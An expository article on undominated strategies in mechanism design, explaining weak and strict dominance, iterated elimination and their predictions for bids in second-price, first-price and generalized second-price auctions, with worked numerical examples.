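# Undominated strategies in mechanism design: what they predict about bids

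## Bids, values and dominated strategies

Mechanism design is the branch of game theory that studies how to write the rules of auctions, markets and elections when the participants know things that the designer does not. The seller of a painting may want it to go to whoever values it most, but only the bidders know what it is worth to them, and under many rules they gain by hiding it. The designer therefore needs to predict how people will bid. A very cautious prediction assumes only that nobody plays a *dominated* strategy, meaning one for which some other strategy does at least as well in every case and better in at least one. The remaining strategies are *undominated*. Depending on the rules, they may be a single bid, an interval of bids around the bidder's true value, or almost every possible bid.

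The word *mechanism* goes back to the economist Leonid Hurwicz, who defined it as a game in which participants send messages to each other or to a centre, and a rule fixed in advance assigns an outcome to every possible collection of messages (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2007*, 2007). In an auction, the messages are bids, and the outcome is who gets the good and who pays what.

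A bidder's *value*, written $v$, is what the good is worth to her in money. Nisan's *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)* lays out the standard model, in which values are *private*, meaning that each bidder knows her own value and nothing a rival knows would change it. This model fits drilling rights poorly, since a rival's geological survey might change everyone's estimate. A bidder's utility is her value for what she receives minus her payment. On a scale from 0 to 1, a bidder with value 0.8 who wins at a price of 0.6 gains 0.2, and if she loses and pays nothing she gains 0.

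A strategy is a rule that gives a bid for every value the bidder might have. Under the strategy "bid half your value", for example, a bidder with a value of 0.8 bids 0.4. Once the value is fixed, comparing strategies means comparing bids.

### Strict and weak dominance

Suppose a trader must choose one of four market stalls before learning whether a rival will open to the north or south. Her earnings are as follows.

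| Stall | Rival opens north | Rival opens south |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 |
| B | 3 | 0 |
| C | 2 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 4 |

Stall A earns more than stall C wherever the rival opens, so A *strictly dominates* C. A only *weakly dominates* B, because it earns the same as B if the rival goes north and more if the rival goes south. No stall dominates A, and none dominates D, because D earns the most of any stall when the rival goes south. A trader who avoids weakly dominated stalls therefore chooses A or D, and the assumption gives no reason to expect one over the other. If she avoided only strictly dominated stalls, she might also choose B. *A Complexity Result for Undominated-Strategy Implementation* (Carroll, 2014) makes the general point that strict dominance leaves more strategies undominated.

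For auctions the definition reads like this. Let $u(b, r)$ be the utility of a bidder with value $v$ when she bids $b$ and her rivals' bids are $r$. The bid $b'$ weakly dominates $b$ if

$$u(b', r) \ge u(b, r) \text{ for every } r, \quad \text{and} \quad u(b', r) > u(b, r) \text{ for at least one } r.$$

Strict dominance requires the strict inequality for every $r$. Without further qualification, "dominated" means weakly dominated from here on.

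The table omits the rival's earnings, and the trader can cross off B and C without knowing what the rival wants or believes, or whether the rival is thinking at all. But to cross off a stall, the trader needs a single other stall that earns at least as much in every column. A earns more than D in the north but less in the south, so both stay.

In a finite game, every player has at least one undominated strategy. *Game Implementation* (2022) proves this by starting from any strategy and, as long as the current strategy is dominated, moving to one that dominates it. This chain never returns to an earlier strategy, so with finitely many strategies it must end at an undominated one. With infinitely many strategies the chain may never end, and some designers have exploited this loophole.

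### Why truth dominates in a second-price auction

In *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders* (1961), Vickrey proposed selling a single item by sealed bids, where the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. A random draw among the top bidders breaks ties, as in the version Krishna analyses in *Auction Theory* (2009).

In a second-price auction, the only rival bid that matters to a bidder is the highest one, $p$. Brown University's *Second-Price Sealed-Bid Auctions* (2025), a set of course notes, builds a very short proof on this. The bidder pays $p$ if she wins and nothing if she loses. Her own bid determines whether she gets the good at price $p$, but doesn't affect $p$.

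The bidder with value 0.8 is considering a bid of 0.7 or 0.9 instead. The table shows her utility for different values of $p$ when she has one rival, so a tie gives her an even chance of winning.

| Highest rival bid $p$ | Bid 0.7 | Bid 0.8 | Bid 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.80 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 0 | 0 | −0.05 |
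| 0.90 | 0 | 0 | −0.05 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Start with the low bid of 0.7, compared with the truth.

- If $p$ is below 0.7, both bids win and both cost $p$. No difference.
- If $p$ is exactly 0.7, the low bid ties and wins only some of the time, while 0.8 wins for certain and gains 0.1. Truth does better.
- If $p$ lies between 0.7 and 0.8, the low bid loses a good that she could have had for less than it is worth to her. Truth does better by $0.8 - p$. Parman (2017), in lecture slides, points to this case as the reason why truth sometimes does better than an underbid and does not merely match it.
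- If $p$ is 0.8 or more, the low bid loses and gains nothing. The truthful bid either loses too or wins a tie at a price of 0.8, which also gains nothing.

Now the high bid of 0.9.

- If $p$ is below 0.8, both bids win at the same price.
- If $p$ is exactly 0.8, the high bid wins at a price equal to her value and gains 0, as does the truthful bid.
- If $p$ lies between 0.8 and 0.9, the high bid wins and she pays more than the good is worth to her. She loses $p - 0.8$, where the truth would have cost her nothing.
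- If $p$ is exactly 0.9, the high bid ties and, whenever it wins the draw, loses her 0.1.
- If $p$ is above 0.9, both bids lose.

The same argument works for any value $v$ and any other bid $b$. Bidding $v$ and bidding $b$ give different utilities only when $p$ falls between them or equals $b$, and in all of those cases bidding $v$ gives the higher utility. Bidding one's value therefore weakly dominates every other bid and is the only undominated bid. The dominance is only weak, since all three bids in the table gain nothing against a rival bid of 0.95.

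Vickrey added the condition that there be no collusion, and he also worried that the seller might cheat. If the seller could see a bid of 0.8 and add a fake bid of 0.79, the price would depend on the bidder's own bid and the proof would fail. He suggested that a trustworthy third party hold and certify the bids.

A mechanism is *truthful* if reporting the true value is at least as good as any other report, whatever the others do. Economists also call such a mechanism "incentive compatible" or "strategy-proof", and they often say that truth is a "dominant strategy". Börgers and Li (2018), in *Strategically Simple Mechanisms*, warn that "dominant" here only means optimal whatever the others do, which differs slightly from weak dominance in game theory. The difference matters for predicting bids. Suppose a shop sells at a fixed price of 0.5 to anyone who reports a value of at least 0.5. This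 mechanism is truthful, but a buyer with value 0.8 gains 0.3 from every report between 0.5 and 1, so all of those reports are undominated. Truthfulness guarantees that the true value is undominated, but ruling out all other reports requires a further property, which the second-price auction has.

### A set of bids against an equilibrium bid

Most auctions have no bid that is best in every case. In a first-price auction the winner pays her own bid, so a bidder with value 0.8 who bids 0.8 cannot gain anything. She should bid less, but how much less depends on the highest rival bid. As Nisan remarks, she would bid just above it if she knew it, but she doesn't.

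The usual way to predict bids is to look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one for each bidder, such that no bidder can gain by changing only her own. Vickrey solved the case of $N$ bidders whose values are all equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. In equilibrium, each bids $(N-1)/N$ of her value, so with one rival the bidder with value 0.8 bids 0.4. To check this, note that if the rival bids half of her own value, the rival's bids are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5. A bid $b$ in that range then wins with probability $2b$, so the expected gain is $2b(0.8 - b)$, which peaks at $b = 0.4$.

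The best bid changes with the bidder's belief. If her value and the rules stay the same but she expects the rival's bid to fall evenly between 0.5 and 0.7, her expected gain is $(0.8 - b)(b - 0.5)/0.2$, which peaks at 0.65. Each of the bids 0.4 and 0.65 is the unique best choice under some belief, so no other bid does at least as well in every case, and both are undominated. An equilibrium prediction selects one of them by fixing the belief.

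Determining what a bidder expects the others to bid takes substantial assumptions. Vickrey assumed that all bidders have the same probability distributions in mind, and that each can work out how the others turn values into bids, perhaps from long observation or, he suggested, from studying an analysis like his. In *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, Aumann and Brandenburger (1995) examined what players would have to know for their expectations to form an equilibrium. With two players, it is enough that each knows the payoffs, knows that the other is rational, and knows what the other expects her to do. With three or more, their result also requires a common prior, meaning that any differences in the players' probabilities come from differences in information. The players' expectations must also be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows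 them, and so on. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, since players can reach an equilibrium by luck, but the paper's examples show that the theorems fail if any one condition is dropped.

There may also be several equilibria. In a simple example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015), Ann and Bob each pick one of two options and both earn 1 if their choices match. Matching on either option is an equilibrium. The second-price auction even has equilibria in which the good goes to the bidder who values it less. Suppose a bidder with value 0.8 bids 0 and a rival with value 0.3 bids 1. The rival wins and pays nothing. The first bidder could win only by bidding at least 1 and paying 1, which is more than the good is worth to that bidder, so neither has a reason to change. Yet both bids are weakly dominated, so assuming only that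 bidders avoid dominated bids is enough to rule out this equilibrium.

Multiple equilibria also complicate the *revelation principle*, a foundational result that lets a designer replace any mechanism with one that simply asks for values and in which honest answers form an equilibrium. Whitmeyer (2026), in *Principal Revelations of the Revelation Principle*, proves that this replacement is harmless in every environment only if the designer assumes that the agents will play her favourite equilibrium. But where she can use money payments freely and everyone's utility is additive in money, she can get arbitrarily close to the same payoff with a mechanism whose only equilibrium is the honest one.

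Avoiding dominated strategies requires much less of the bidders. *Single-Value Combinatorial Auctions and Algorithmic Implementation in Undominated Strategies*, by Babaioff, Lavi and Pavlov, assumes that a player is willing to swap a strategy for another that dominates it. She needs to know the rules and her own payoffs. She does not have to coordinate with anyone or believe that her rivals are rational, although eliminating dominated strategies repeatedly does require that belief. The assumption is also usable where nobody has a probability distribution to start from, and *Segmentation, Incentives and Privacy* (2018) adopts it for this reason. The drawback, as Babaioff and colleagues concede, is that the analyst cannot tell which undominated strategy a player will choose, and the player may well regret her choice afterwards.

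### Why designers took up the weaker assumption

Economists study sets of undominated bids largely because, as Börgers and Li write, the truthful mechanisms for many problems are few and unattractive. For example, when one seller faces one buyer, with no outside subsidy and no risk of loss for either side, the only truthful mechanisms set a price that does not depend on what either party knows. If that price is 0.5, a seller who values the good at 0.55 will not sell it to a buyer who values it at 0.9. Equilibrium analysis gives the designer more options but requires strong assumptions about beliefs, and Carroll describes undominated strategies as a potentially appealing middle ground. Economists still use this approach to avoid impossibility results. By also removing weakly dominated messages, *Robust Mechanism Design on Networks with Externalities* (2026) constructs an efficient mechanism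 for some networks where a stricter standard of robustness allows none.

Computer scientists came to the idea because of limits on computation. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism generalizes Vickrey's rule and stays truthful when there are many goods and bidders want bundles of them. But it requires the auctioneer to find the allocation with the highest total value, which is computationally infeasible for most interesting problems. Approximate solutions are feasible, but requiring truthfulness limits which algorithms can be used. Babaioff and colleagues reported in 2009 that with $m$ goods, an algorithm that ignores incentives can come within a factor of about $\sqrt{m}$ of the best total value, while the best deterministic truthful mechanism then known guaranteed only a factor of about $m/\sqrt{\log m}$. For 10,000 goods, ignoring constants, these factors are 100 and roughly 3,000.

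One auction achieves a guarantee close to $\sqrt{m}$ for bidders who want any one of several bundles and value each of them equally. A losing bidder can raise her bid or narrow the bundle she requests, and neither choice is always right. The guarantee holds whichever she chooses, as long as she does not drop out before bidding up to her true value and narrowing her request to a bundle she wants.

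## Choosing the elimination rule: strict or weak, once or repeatedly

In a second-price auction, eliminating weakly dominated bids leaves only the truthful bid, while eliminating only strictly dominated bids rules out nothing. Suppose the bidder with value 0.8 faces a rival who bids 1. Every bid below 1 loses and earns 0, and no bid can earn more against that rival. A strictly dominating bid would have to earn more against every rival bid, so no bid below 1 is strictly dominated. The bid of 1 is not strictly dominated either, because it wins the good for free when the rival bids 0, and no other bid can earn more than that.

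### What each rule assumes about beliefs

The two rules differ in what the bidder may believe. A belief assigns a probability to each combination of strategies that the rivals might play, and a *full-support* belief gives every combination a positive probability. In a finite game, a strategy is strictly dominated exactly when no belief makes it a best choice, and weakly dominated exactly when no full-support belief does. A strategy that is not weakly dominated is called *admissible*. *A Primer on Strategic Games* (2011) credits the results for two-player games to David Pearce's 1984 work. With three or more players, beliefs must allow for correlation. For instance, a bidder may think that her two rivals will both bid high or both bid low.

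The market stalls from the previous section show both results at work. Let $q$ be the trader's probability that her rival opens to the north. Her expected earnings are:

| Stall | Rival opens north | Rival opens south | Expected earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | $1 + 2q$ |
| B | 3 | 0 | $3q$ |
| C | 2 | 0 | $2q$ |
| D | 0 | 4 | $4 - 4q$ |

Stall A is best when $q$ is at least one half, and D is best when $q$ is at most one half. C is never best, so strict dominance removes it. B ties with A if the trader is certain that the rival will go north, but A is better if the trader has any doubt, so only weak dominance removes B.

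In the second-price auction, a bidder with value 0.8 loses nothing by bidding 0.7 if she is certain that the highest rival bid will be below 0.7 or above 0.8. She might have good reason to be certain, for example if she knows that her only rival cannot pay more than 0.3. Eliminating weakly dominated bids assumes that she is never this certain. The assumption is mild when her rivals are strangers, but stronger when she has competed with them for years.

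When bids can take any value in a range, the condition "every rival bid has positive probability" needs rewording, because a belief spread over the range can give each single bid probability zero. *Robust Mechanism Design on Networks with Externalities* requires positive probability for every open set of possibilities, such as every open interval of rival bids. Such beliefs rule out a strategy that does worse throughout some interval and never does better. The bid of 0.7 is still eliminated, because it does worse than a truthful bid whenever the highest rival bid is between 0.7 and 0.8.

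### Dominance by a mixture

The belief results hold only if the analyst also checks each strategy against *mixed strategies*, in which a player chooses among her options at random with fixed probabilities. Suppose the trader could also rent a stall E, which earns 1 if the rival goes north and 2 if the rival goes south. No single stall dominates E, because A, B and C earn less than E in the south and D earns less in the north. But if she tosses a coin to choose between A and D, she earns more than E on average in both cases, 1.5 in the north and 2.5 in the south.

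The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that game theorists dispute whether players really randomize in this way, but the argument doesn't require the trader to do so. E's expected earnings are $2 - q$, which exceed A's only if $q$ is below one third and D's only if $q$ is above two thirds. So whatever she believes, either A or D does better than E. An analyst who compares stalls only in pairs would keep E, even though no belief makes it the best choice.

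For this reason, Chiesa, Micali and Zhu (2018) count a strategy as undominated only if no mixed strategy weakly dominates it. Their paper, *Knightian Auctions*, studies bidders who know their own values only roughly.

### Why the definition needs "strictly better somewhere"

Under some definitions, one strategy dominates another if it does at least as well in every case. Chiesa and colleagues call this "very weak" dominance and warn that it is unsuitable for elimination, because two equivalent strategies may eliminate each other and leave no strategies.

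In the fixed-price shop from the previous section, the buyer gains the same from every report between 0.5 and 1, so the reports 0.6 and 0.9 each do at least as well as the other in every case. If a report could eliminate another without being strictly better in at least one case, these two would eliminate each other, and so would all the other reports from 0.5 up. Reports below 0.5 give her nothing, so they would be eliminated too. The analyst would then predict that the buyer makes no report, although she has many equally good ones.

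With the clause included, every player in a finite game still has an undominated strategy when mixtures count as possible dominators. Under any full-support belief, at least one of the player's finitely many strategies has the highest expected payoff, and by the result above nothing weakly dominates it. The same argument applies to the smaller game left after each elimination, so repeating the process never removes all of a player's strategies.

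### Repeating the elimination

After one round of elimination, an analyst can eliminate dominated strategies again in the smaller game. A strategy that was worth keeping because it did well against some rival move may become dominated once that move is gone.

Each further round of elimination adds an assumption. The first round requires a player to know only her own payoffs. For the second, she must also know her rivals' payoffs and expect them to avoid dominated strategies. For the third, she must also expect them to expect this of their own rivals. If the rounds continue without limit, the usual justification is common knowledge that players avoid dominated strategies.

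In a finite game, the order of elimination does not affect which strategies survive under strict dominance. If one strategy earns more than another against every combination of opponents' strategies, it still earns more after some of those combinations are eliminated. The order can matter under weak dominance, because one strategy may do better than another against only a single combination, and eliminating that combination leaves the two tied.

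Samuelson (1991), in *Dominated Strategies and Common Knowledge*, gives a small example. One player chooses a row and the other a column, and each cell lists the row player's payoff first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 3, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Middle | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Bottom | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

Top earns the row player more than Middle or Bottom in both columns, so she should choose Top. The column player's choice is harder to determine.

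- Suppose the analyst deletes Middle and then turns to the columns. Left now earns the column player 2 or 1, and Right earns 2 or 0. Left weakly dominates Right, and the prediction is Top and Left.
- Suppose the analyst deletes Bottom instead. Left now earns 2 or 0, and Right earns 2 or 1. Right weakly dominates Left, and the prediction is Top and Right.
- Suppose the analyst deletes Middle and Bottom together. The column player earns 2 from either column, and both survive.

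The row player earns 3 under one prediction and 2 under another, although the players are the same. A common convention is to delete all players' weakly dominated strategies at once in each round. *A Conceptually Well-Founded Characterization of Iterated Admissibility* (2019) defines the process this way. The convention produces a unique answer, but it does not explain why the players would reason in that order.

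Samuelson also asked whether repeated weak elimination really follows from common knowledge that players avoid weakly dominated strategies. He proved that it does not, and that in some games this common knowledge is impossible. His example has only four cells:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Bottom | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |

Top weakly dominates Bottom, but only because Top earns more if the column player chooses Right. So if Right is possible, the row player chooses Top. The column player anticipates this and chooses Left. But if the row player knows that the column player will choose Left, she earns 1 from either Top or Bottom and has no reason to avoid Bottom. If Bottom is possible, the column player has a reason to choose Right, and the argument starts again. Samuelson shows that no consistent set of choices ends the cycle.

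Repeated elimination hides this difficulty. It deletes Bottom, then Right, leaving Top and Left. But the only reason to delete Bottom was that the other player might choose Right. As Samuelson explains, players avoid weakly dominated strategies because they can never be entirely sure what others will do, but common knowledge can remove that uncertainty.

*The Role of Monotonicity in the Epistemic Analysis of Strategic Games* (2010) concludes that, in its framework, weak dominance cannot serve on its own as a concept of rationality. Other papers propose more elaborate foundations. *A Conceptually Well-Founded Characterization of Iterated Admissibility*, for example, uses an "all I know" operator to describe a player who knows nothing about the others except that they are rational in the relevant sense.

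### One weak round, then strict rounds

Dekel and Fudenberg (1990), in *Rational Behavior with Payoff Uncertainty*, proposed deleting all weakly dominated strategies once and then repeatedly deleting strictly dominated ones.

The argument starts from the fact that players are rarely certain of each other's payoffs. A player knows her own payoffs, so she can carry out the first round of weak elimination without assuming anything about her rivals. In later rounds, she must rely on her rivals not choosing certain strategies. A tiny chance that they will do so anyway won't reverse the ranking of two of her strategies if one earns clearly more against everything her rivals are likely to do. But it can decide between strategies that tie against all those likely choices.

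To make this precise, Dekel and Fudenberg consider games in which each player is almost certainly "sane", with the payoffs in the table, but has a small chance of being "crazy", meaning indifferent among all her strategies. In Samuelson's game with three rows, the column player is then nearly sure that her opponent will play Top, which gives her 2 from either column. She should choose Right if she thinks Middle is the more likely mistake, and Left if she thinks Bottom is. Both columns are reasonable, and the Dekel–Fudenberg procedure keeps both. Their main result is that the procedure keeps exactly the strategies that can survive repeated weak elimination in some sequence of games where the chance of a crazy type shrinks towards zero.

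The paradox in the four-cell game also disappears. The weak round deletes Bottom. Against Top, Left earns the column player 1 and Right earns her 0, so a strict round deletes Right. The row player is now nearly certain that the column player will choose Left, but her small remaining doubt makes Top strictly better than Bottom.

Börgers (1994), in *Weak Dominance and Approximate Common Knowledge*, reached the same procedure without assuming that anyone doubts the payoffs. He assumed that players maximise expected utility, that they hold full-support beliefs, and that both facts are *approximate* common knowledge, which means roughly that everyone thinks them very likely, thinks it very likely that everyone else does, and so on. The common knowledge is only approximate because a player who is certain that others will avoid a strategy cannot also hold full-support beliefs. In finite games, players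 meet these conditions if and only if they choose strategies that survive one weak round followed by repeated strict rounds.

The drawback of Dekel and Fudenberg's procedure is that its predictions are less precise. They point out that it permits cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma played a fixed number of times, even though either player gains by betraying the other in each play and the Nash equilibria of the repeated game contain no cooperation.

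For a mechanism designer, the most cautious choice that still narrows the predictions is usually a single weak round. This is also the standard in the literature on implementation in undominated strategies, where the goal is for every combination of undominated strategies to give an acceptable outcome. Adding strict rounds requires the designer to believe that agents have a fairly good idea of each other's payoffs and reasoning, and adding more weak rounds requires her to believe that they are certain of both.

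### Where further weak rounds change the outcome

Two papers from 2026 show what the choice can do to a mechanism.

*From the Social Choice Problem to a Collusion-Proof Tendering Mechanism* (Csóka, 2026) examines the AGV mechanism, named after Arrow, d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet. The mechanism pays each agent the expected effect of her report on the others' payoffs and charges the cost to the other agents, so payments always sum to zero. Honest reporting is an equilibrium. In Csóka's example, three agents choose between no investment, a small one and a big one. Agents 1 and 2 each have a private type, low or high with equal probability. Agent 3 has no private information.

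| Payoff before transfers | None | Small | Big |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1, low / high type | 0 | 10 / 20 | 20 / 32 |
| Agent 2, low / high type | 0 | 0 | 5 / 10 |
| Agent 3 | 0 | −10 | −30 |

The mechanism makes no investment if agent 1 reports low. If agent 1 reports high, it makes the small investment when agent 2 reports low and the big one when agent 2 reports high. When both agents report honestly, this always maximizes the total payoff. Under the AGV transfers, reporting high instead of low costs 15 for agent 1 and 4 for agent 2. Repeated weak elimination then runs as follows.

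1. If agent 1's type is high, reporting high gains her $20 - 15 = 5$ when agent 2 reports low and $32 - 15 = 17$ when agent 2 reports high. She therefore reports high, which means that agent 1 reports high at least half of the time.
2. If agent 2's type is high, reporting high is worth 10 to her whenever agent 1 also reports high. That is worth at least 5 on average and costs 4, so she reports high. Agent 2 now reports high at least half of the time.
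3. If agent 1's type is low, reporting high loses her 5 when agent 2 reports low and gains her 5 when agent 2 reports high. Given the previous step, exaggerating never loses on average and sometimes gains. It weakly dominates honesty, and agent 1 now always reports high.
4. If agent 2's type is low, reporting high is now certain to gain her 5 and costs 4. She exaggerates as well.

Both agents end up reporting high whatever their types, and the mechanism always makes the big investment. When both types are low, the total payoff is −5, whereas no investment would give 0. The average total payoff over the four combinations of types falls from 5.5 to 3.5. Csóka proves that every order of elimination leads to this result.

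The example depends on ties. Csóka also proves that if exactly one decision maximises the total payoff for each combination of types, honest reporting survives every order of elimination. He doubts that this solves the problem, because a tiny change in payoffs can break the ties while leaving the agents in almost the same position.

The Dekel–Fudenberg procedure gives a different answer for the same numbers because it never reaches the third step. If agent 2 is honest, she reports high exactly half of the time, and a low-type agent 1 then earns the same from either report. Exaggeration is therefore not strictly better in every case, so both honest reports and some exaggerations survive. The claim that rational agents *must* misreport here thus relies on a weak elimination that small doubts would undermine, but the claim that they may well misreport holds under both rules.

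*Robust Mechanism Design on Networks with Externalities* describes a setting where additional rounds of weak elimination help the designer, who wants to give a good to whoever values it most without using money. Each agent knows her own value and those of her neighbours in a network, and each benefits somewhat when the good goes to someone who values it highly. If the designer eliminates only messages that no belief justifies, she can guarantee the right outcome only if at least two agents are connected to everyone, but one such agent is enough with repeated weak elimination.

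Under the stricter standard, a difficulty arises when agents believe their reports are irrelevant. Suppose agent 1 knows everyone's value, while agents 2 and 3 each know only agent 1's value and their own. If agent 2 is sure that agent 3 has the highest value and will get the good regardless, she has no reason to correct a false claim that agent 1 values it more than she does.

The paper's mechanism for this network asks agent 1 to name the agent with the highest value, and asks each of the other two whether her own value exceeds agent 1's. If both say no, agent 1 gets the good. If either says yes, the outcome depends on whom agent 1 named. If she named another agent, that agent gets the whole good. If she named herself, the mechanism splits part of the good between her and the agent she ranked next, and destroys the rest.

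Suppose each agent gets half as much benefit from a good that someone else receives as the recipient does. The formula then gives agent 1 and the runner-up one third each and destroys the remaining third. Let agent 1's value be 0.6 and agent 2's be 0.9, with agent 3's lower than both. If agent 2 does not concede, agent 1 earns $0.5 \times 0.9 = 0.45$ by naming agent 2 and $0.6/3 + 0.5 \times 0.9/3 = 0.35$ by naming herself. If both others concede, agent 1 gets the good whatever she says. Honesty therefore weakly dominates lying for agent 1, and the first round deletes her lies. Strict dominance would not delete them, because she might be certain that the others will concede, in which case lying earns her as much as honesty.

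Once agent 1's lies are gone, an agent who values the good more than agent 1 does can no longer gain by conceding and may lose, so the next round deletes that agent's concessions. A further round deletes the false challenges that could deprive agent 1 of the good when agent 1 values it most.

The paper acknowledges, citing Börgers, the objection to these rounds that repeated weak elimination lacks a firm foundation in beliefs. But it reports that a suitable mechanism exists for the same networks under approximate common knowledge, the standard behind the Dekel–Fudenberg procedure. One agent connected to everyone is therefore still enough when the agents have small doubts about each other.

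## Working out which bids survive in standard auctions

A designer who settles on a single weak round still has to find out which bids it leaves. The procedure is the same for every auction:

1. Fix the bidder's value, which is 0.8 in most of the examples below.
2. Take two bids and compare what they earn against every possible combination of rival bids.
3. If one of them never earns more and sometimes earns less, delete it.
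4. For each remaining bid, look for a belief about the rivals under which it earns more than any other bid.

The fourth step proves that a bid survives, because no other bid or mixture of bids can then do at least as well in every case.

Comparing neighbouring bids often saves work. *Recognizing Dominance through Local Improvement* (2026) points out that in a second-price auction where bids come in fixed steps, raising a bid by one step matters only when the highest rival bid equals the lower of the two bids. Raising the bid then benefits the bidder if her value is above that price. In the auctions below, a higher bid can also raise the price of something she would have won anyway, so she has to weigh winning more against paying more. The right balance depends on what her rivals do, so many bids survive.

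### First-price auctions

If a bidder with value 0.8 bids 0.8 in a first-price auction, she earns nothing whether she wins or loses. A bid of 0.4 never loses money, and it earns 0.4 whenever all her rivals bid below 0.4, so it dominates 0.8. It also dominates every bid above 0.8, since those bids lose money whenever they win. One round of elimination therefore removes the truthful bid in a first-price auction, whereas in a second-price auction it is the only bid that survives.

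Every bid above 0 and below 0.8 survives, because each is the unique best bid under some belief about the highest rival bid. A bid of 0.7 is best if the bidder thinks the highest rival bid is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.6 and 0.7. A bid $b$ in that range earns $(0.8 - b)(b - 0.6)/0.1$ on average, which increases up to $b = 0.7$, and anything higher also wins for certain but costs more. A bid of 0.1 is best if the highest rival bid is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 0.1. More generally, any positive bid $b$ below the value $v$ is best if the highest rival bid is spread evenly over a range that ends at $b$ and starts no lower than $2b - v$.

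Whether a bid of 0 survives depends on the tie rule. Suppose there is one rival and a coin toss settles ties. Against a rival bid of 0, a bid of 0 earns 0.4 on average and a bid of 0.1 earns 0.7. Against any higher rival bid, a bid of 0 earns nothing and a bid of 0.1 never loses money, so 0.1 dominates 0. But if the auctioneer always breaks ties in this bidder's favour, the bidder gets the good for free when both bid 0. No other bid earns as much in that case, so 0 survives.

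One round of elimination therefore predicts that the bidder will bid less than her value, but gives almost no information about how much less. With two bidders whose values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, she bids 0.4 in Vickrey's equilibrium, which is the middle of the surviving range.

### What repeated elimination adds

Battigalli and Siniscalchi (2000), in *Rationalizable Bidding in First-Price Auctions*, asked how far reasoning about rivals can narrow this gap. They assumed that bidders maximise expected profit, that they expect any positive bid to have some chance of winning, and that both facts are common knowledge. The first round then leaves the bids between 0 and the bidder's value, as above.

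For the second round, take the two-bidder case with evenly spread values. The rival will bid below her own value. The worst belief the bidder can hold is that the rival bids almost her whole value, which spreads the rival's bids evenly between 0 and 1. A bid $b$ then wins with probability $b$ and earns $b(0.8 - b)$ on average. This peaks at 0.16, when $b = 0.4$. Against a rival who bids less aggressively, a bid of 0.4 does at least as well, so the bidder can expect at least 0.16 whatever she believes. But a bid of $b$ can never earn more than $0.8 - b$, which falls below 0.16 once $b$ is above 0.64. Those bids go. For a general value $v$, the cap is

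$$v - \frac{v^2}{4}.$$

Battigalli and Siniscalchi prove that every positive bid below this cap is still a best reply to some permitted belief. Repeating the calculation with the new cap lowers the cap to about 0.62 for a bidder whose value is 0.8, and they report that it hardly changes after the fourth round.

Repeated elimination never lowers the upper limit on bids to the equilibrium bid. Equilibrium bids survive every round because they are best replies to each other. All positive bids below them also survive. A bid of 0.01, for example, remains reasonable for someone who expects her rival to bid even less. A bidder with value 0.8 may therefore believe that her rival bids just under half the rival's own value. Against that rival she can expect a payoff of about 0.32, so even the most demanding reasoning permits every bid up to $0.8 - 0.32 = 0.48$.

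After two rounds, the cap requires a bidder with value 0.8 to bid at least 20 per cent below her value, and one with value 0.1 to bid at least 2.5 per cent below. This fits a pattern from experiments that Battigalli and Siniscalchi cite, in which people with high values shade their bids proportionally more. The second round gives a more precise prediction than the first, but it relies on the distribution of the rival's value, which the first round did not use.

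Dekel and Wolinsky (2003), in *Rationalizable outcomes of large private-value first-price discrete auctions*, reached a much sharper prediction by changing the auction to one with many bidders, where bids and values come in fixed steps. If everyone also knows that each possible value has at least some minimum probability, repeated elimination leaves only the bid one step below the bidder's value. With steps of 0.1, a bidder with value 0.8 bids 0.7.

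The argument starts with the bidders who have the highest value, 1. Earlier rounds have removed their bids above 0.9. Suppose the lowest bid they have left is 0.5. With enough bidders, many others almost certainly have value 1 too. If any of them bids more than 0.5, a bid of 0.5 loses, and if they all bid 0.5, it ties with all of them. Raising the bid to 0.9 cuts the profit from winning from 0.5 to 0.1, but it raises the chance of winning by far more than a factor of five. So 0.5 is eliminated, as is every other bid below 0.9. Bidders with value 0.9 can now win only if nobody has value 1, and the same reasoning applies to them, one step down.

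This argument eliminates the lowest remaining bid, so there must be one. When bids can be any number, there may be no lowest bid, and a bidder can justify a tiny bid by believing that everyone else will bid even less. Battigalli and Siniscalchi's lower range of bids therefore survives however many bidders take part.

The number of bidders may also have to be very large. When the only possible bids and values are 0, 0.5 and 1, all equally likely, Dekel and Wolinsky's sufficient condition holds with somewhat more than 30 bidders. With 101 equally likely levels, the same formula requires about 120,000. They warn that these bounds are loose, and in the three-level case two bidders are enough to make someone with value 1 bid 0.5. Still, for a few bidders who can bid to the nearest cent, the wide range looks like the safer prediction.

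### Generalized second-price auctions for advertising slots

Search engines have used the generalized second-price auction to sell advertising slots. Advertisers bid an amount per click. The highest bidder gets the slot that attracts the most clicks, the next-highest gets the next slot, and so on. For each click, advertisers pay the bid ranked just below their own. Search engines also weight bids by the quality of each advertisement, but the examples here treat all advertisements as equally good.

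In a generalized second price auction, an advertiser never does better by bidding above their value than by bidding exactly that value. Caragiannis, Kaklamanis and colleagues (2012) compare the two bids in *Bounding the inefficiency of outcomes in generalized second price auctions*. If the next bid below the overbid is higher than the advertiser's value, the advertiser pays more for each click than it is worth to them. Otherwise, the truthful bid wins the same slot at the same price.

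A bid below the value can earn more or less than a truthful bid, depending on what rivals bid. Suppose a click is worth 0.8 to an advertiser, and two slots attract 100 and 80 clicks. Her two rivals bid 0.7 and 0.1. A truthful bid wins the top slot at 0.7 per click and earns $100 \times 0.1 = 10$. A bid of 0.5 wins the lower slot at 0.1 per click and earns $80 \times 0.7 = 56$. But if the rivals bid 0.7 and 0.6, the truthful bid still earns 10, while a bid of 0.5 wins no slot. So neither bid dominates the other.

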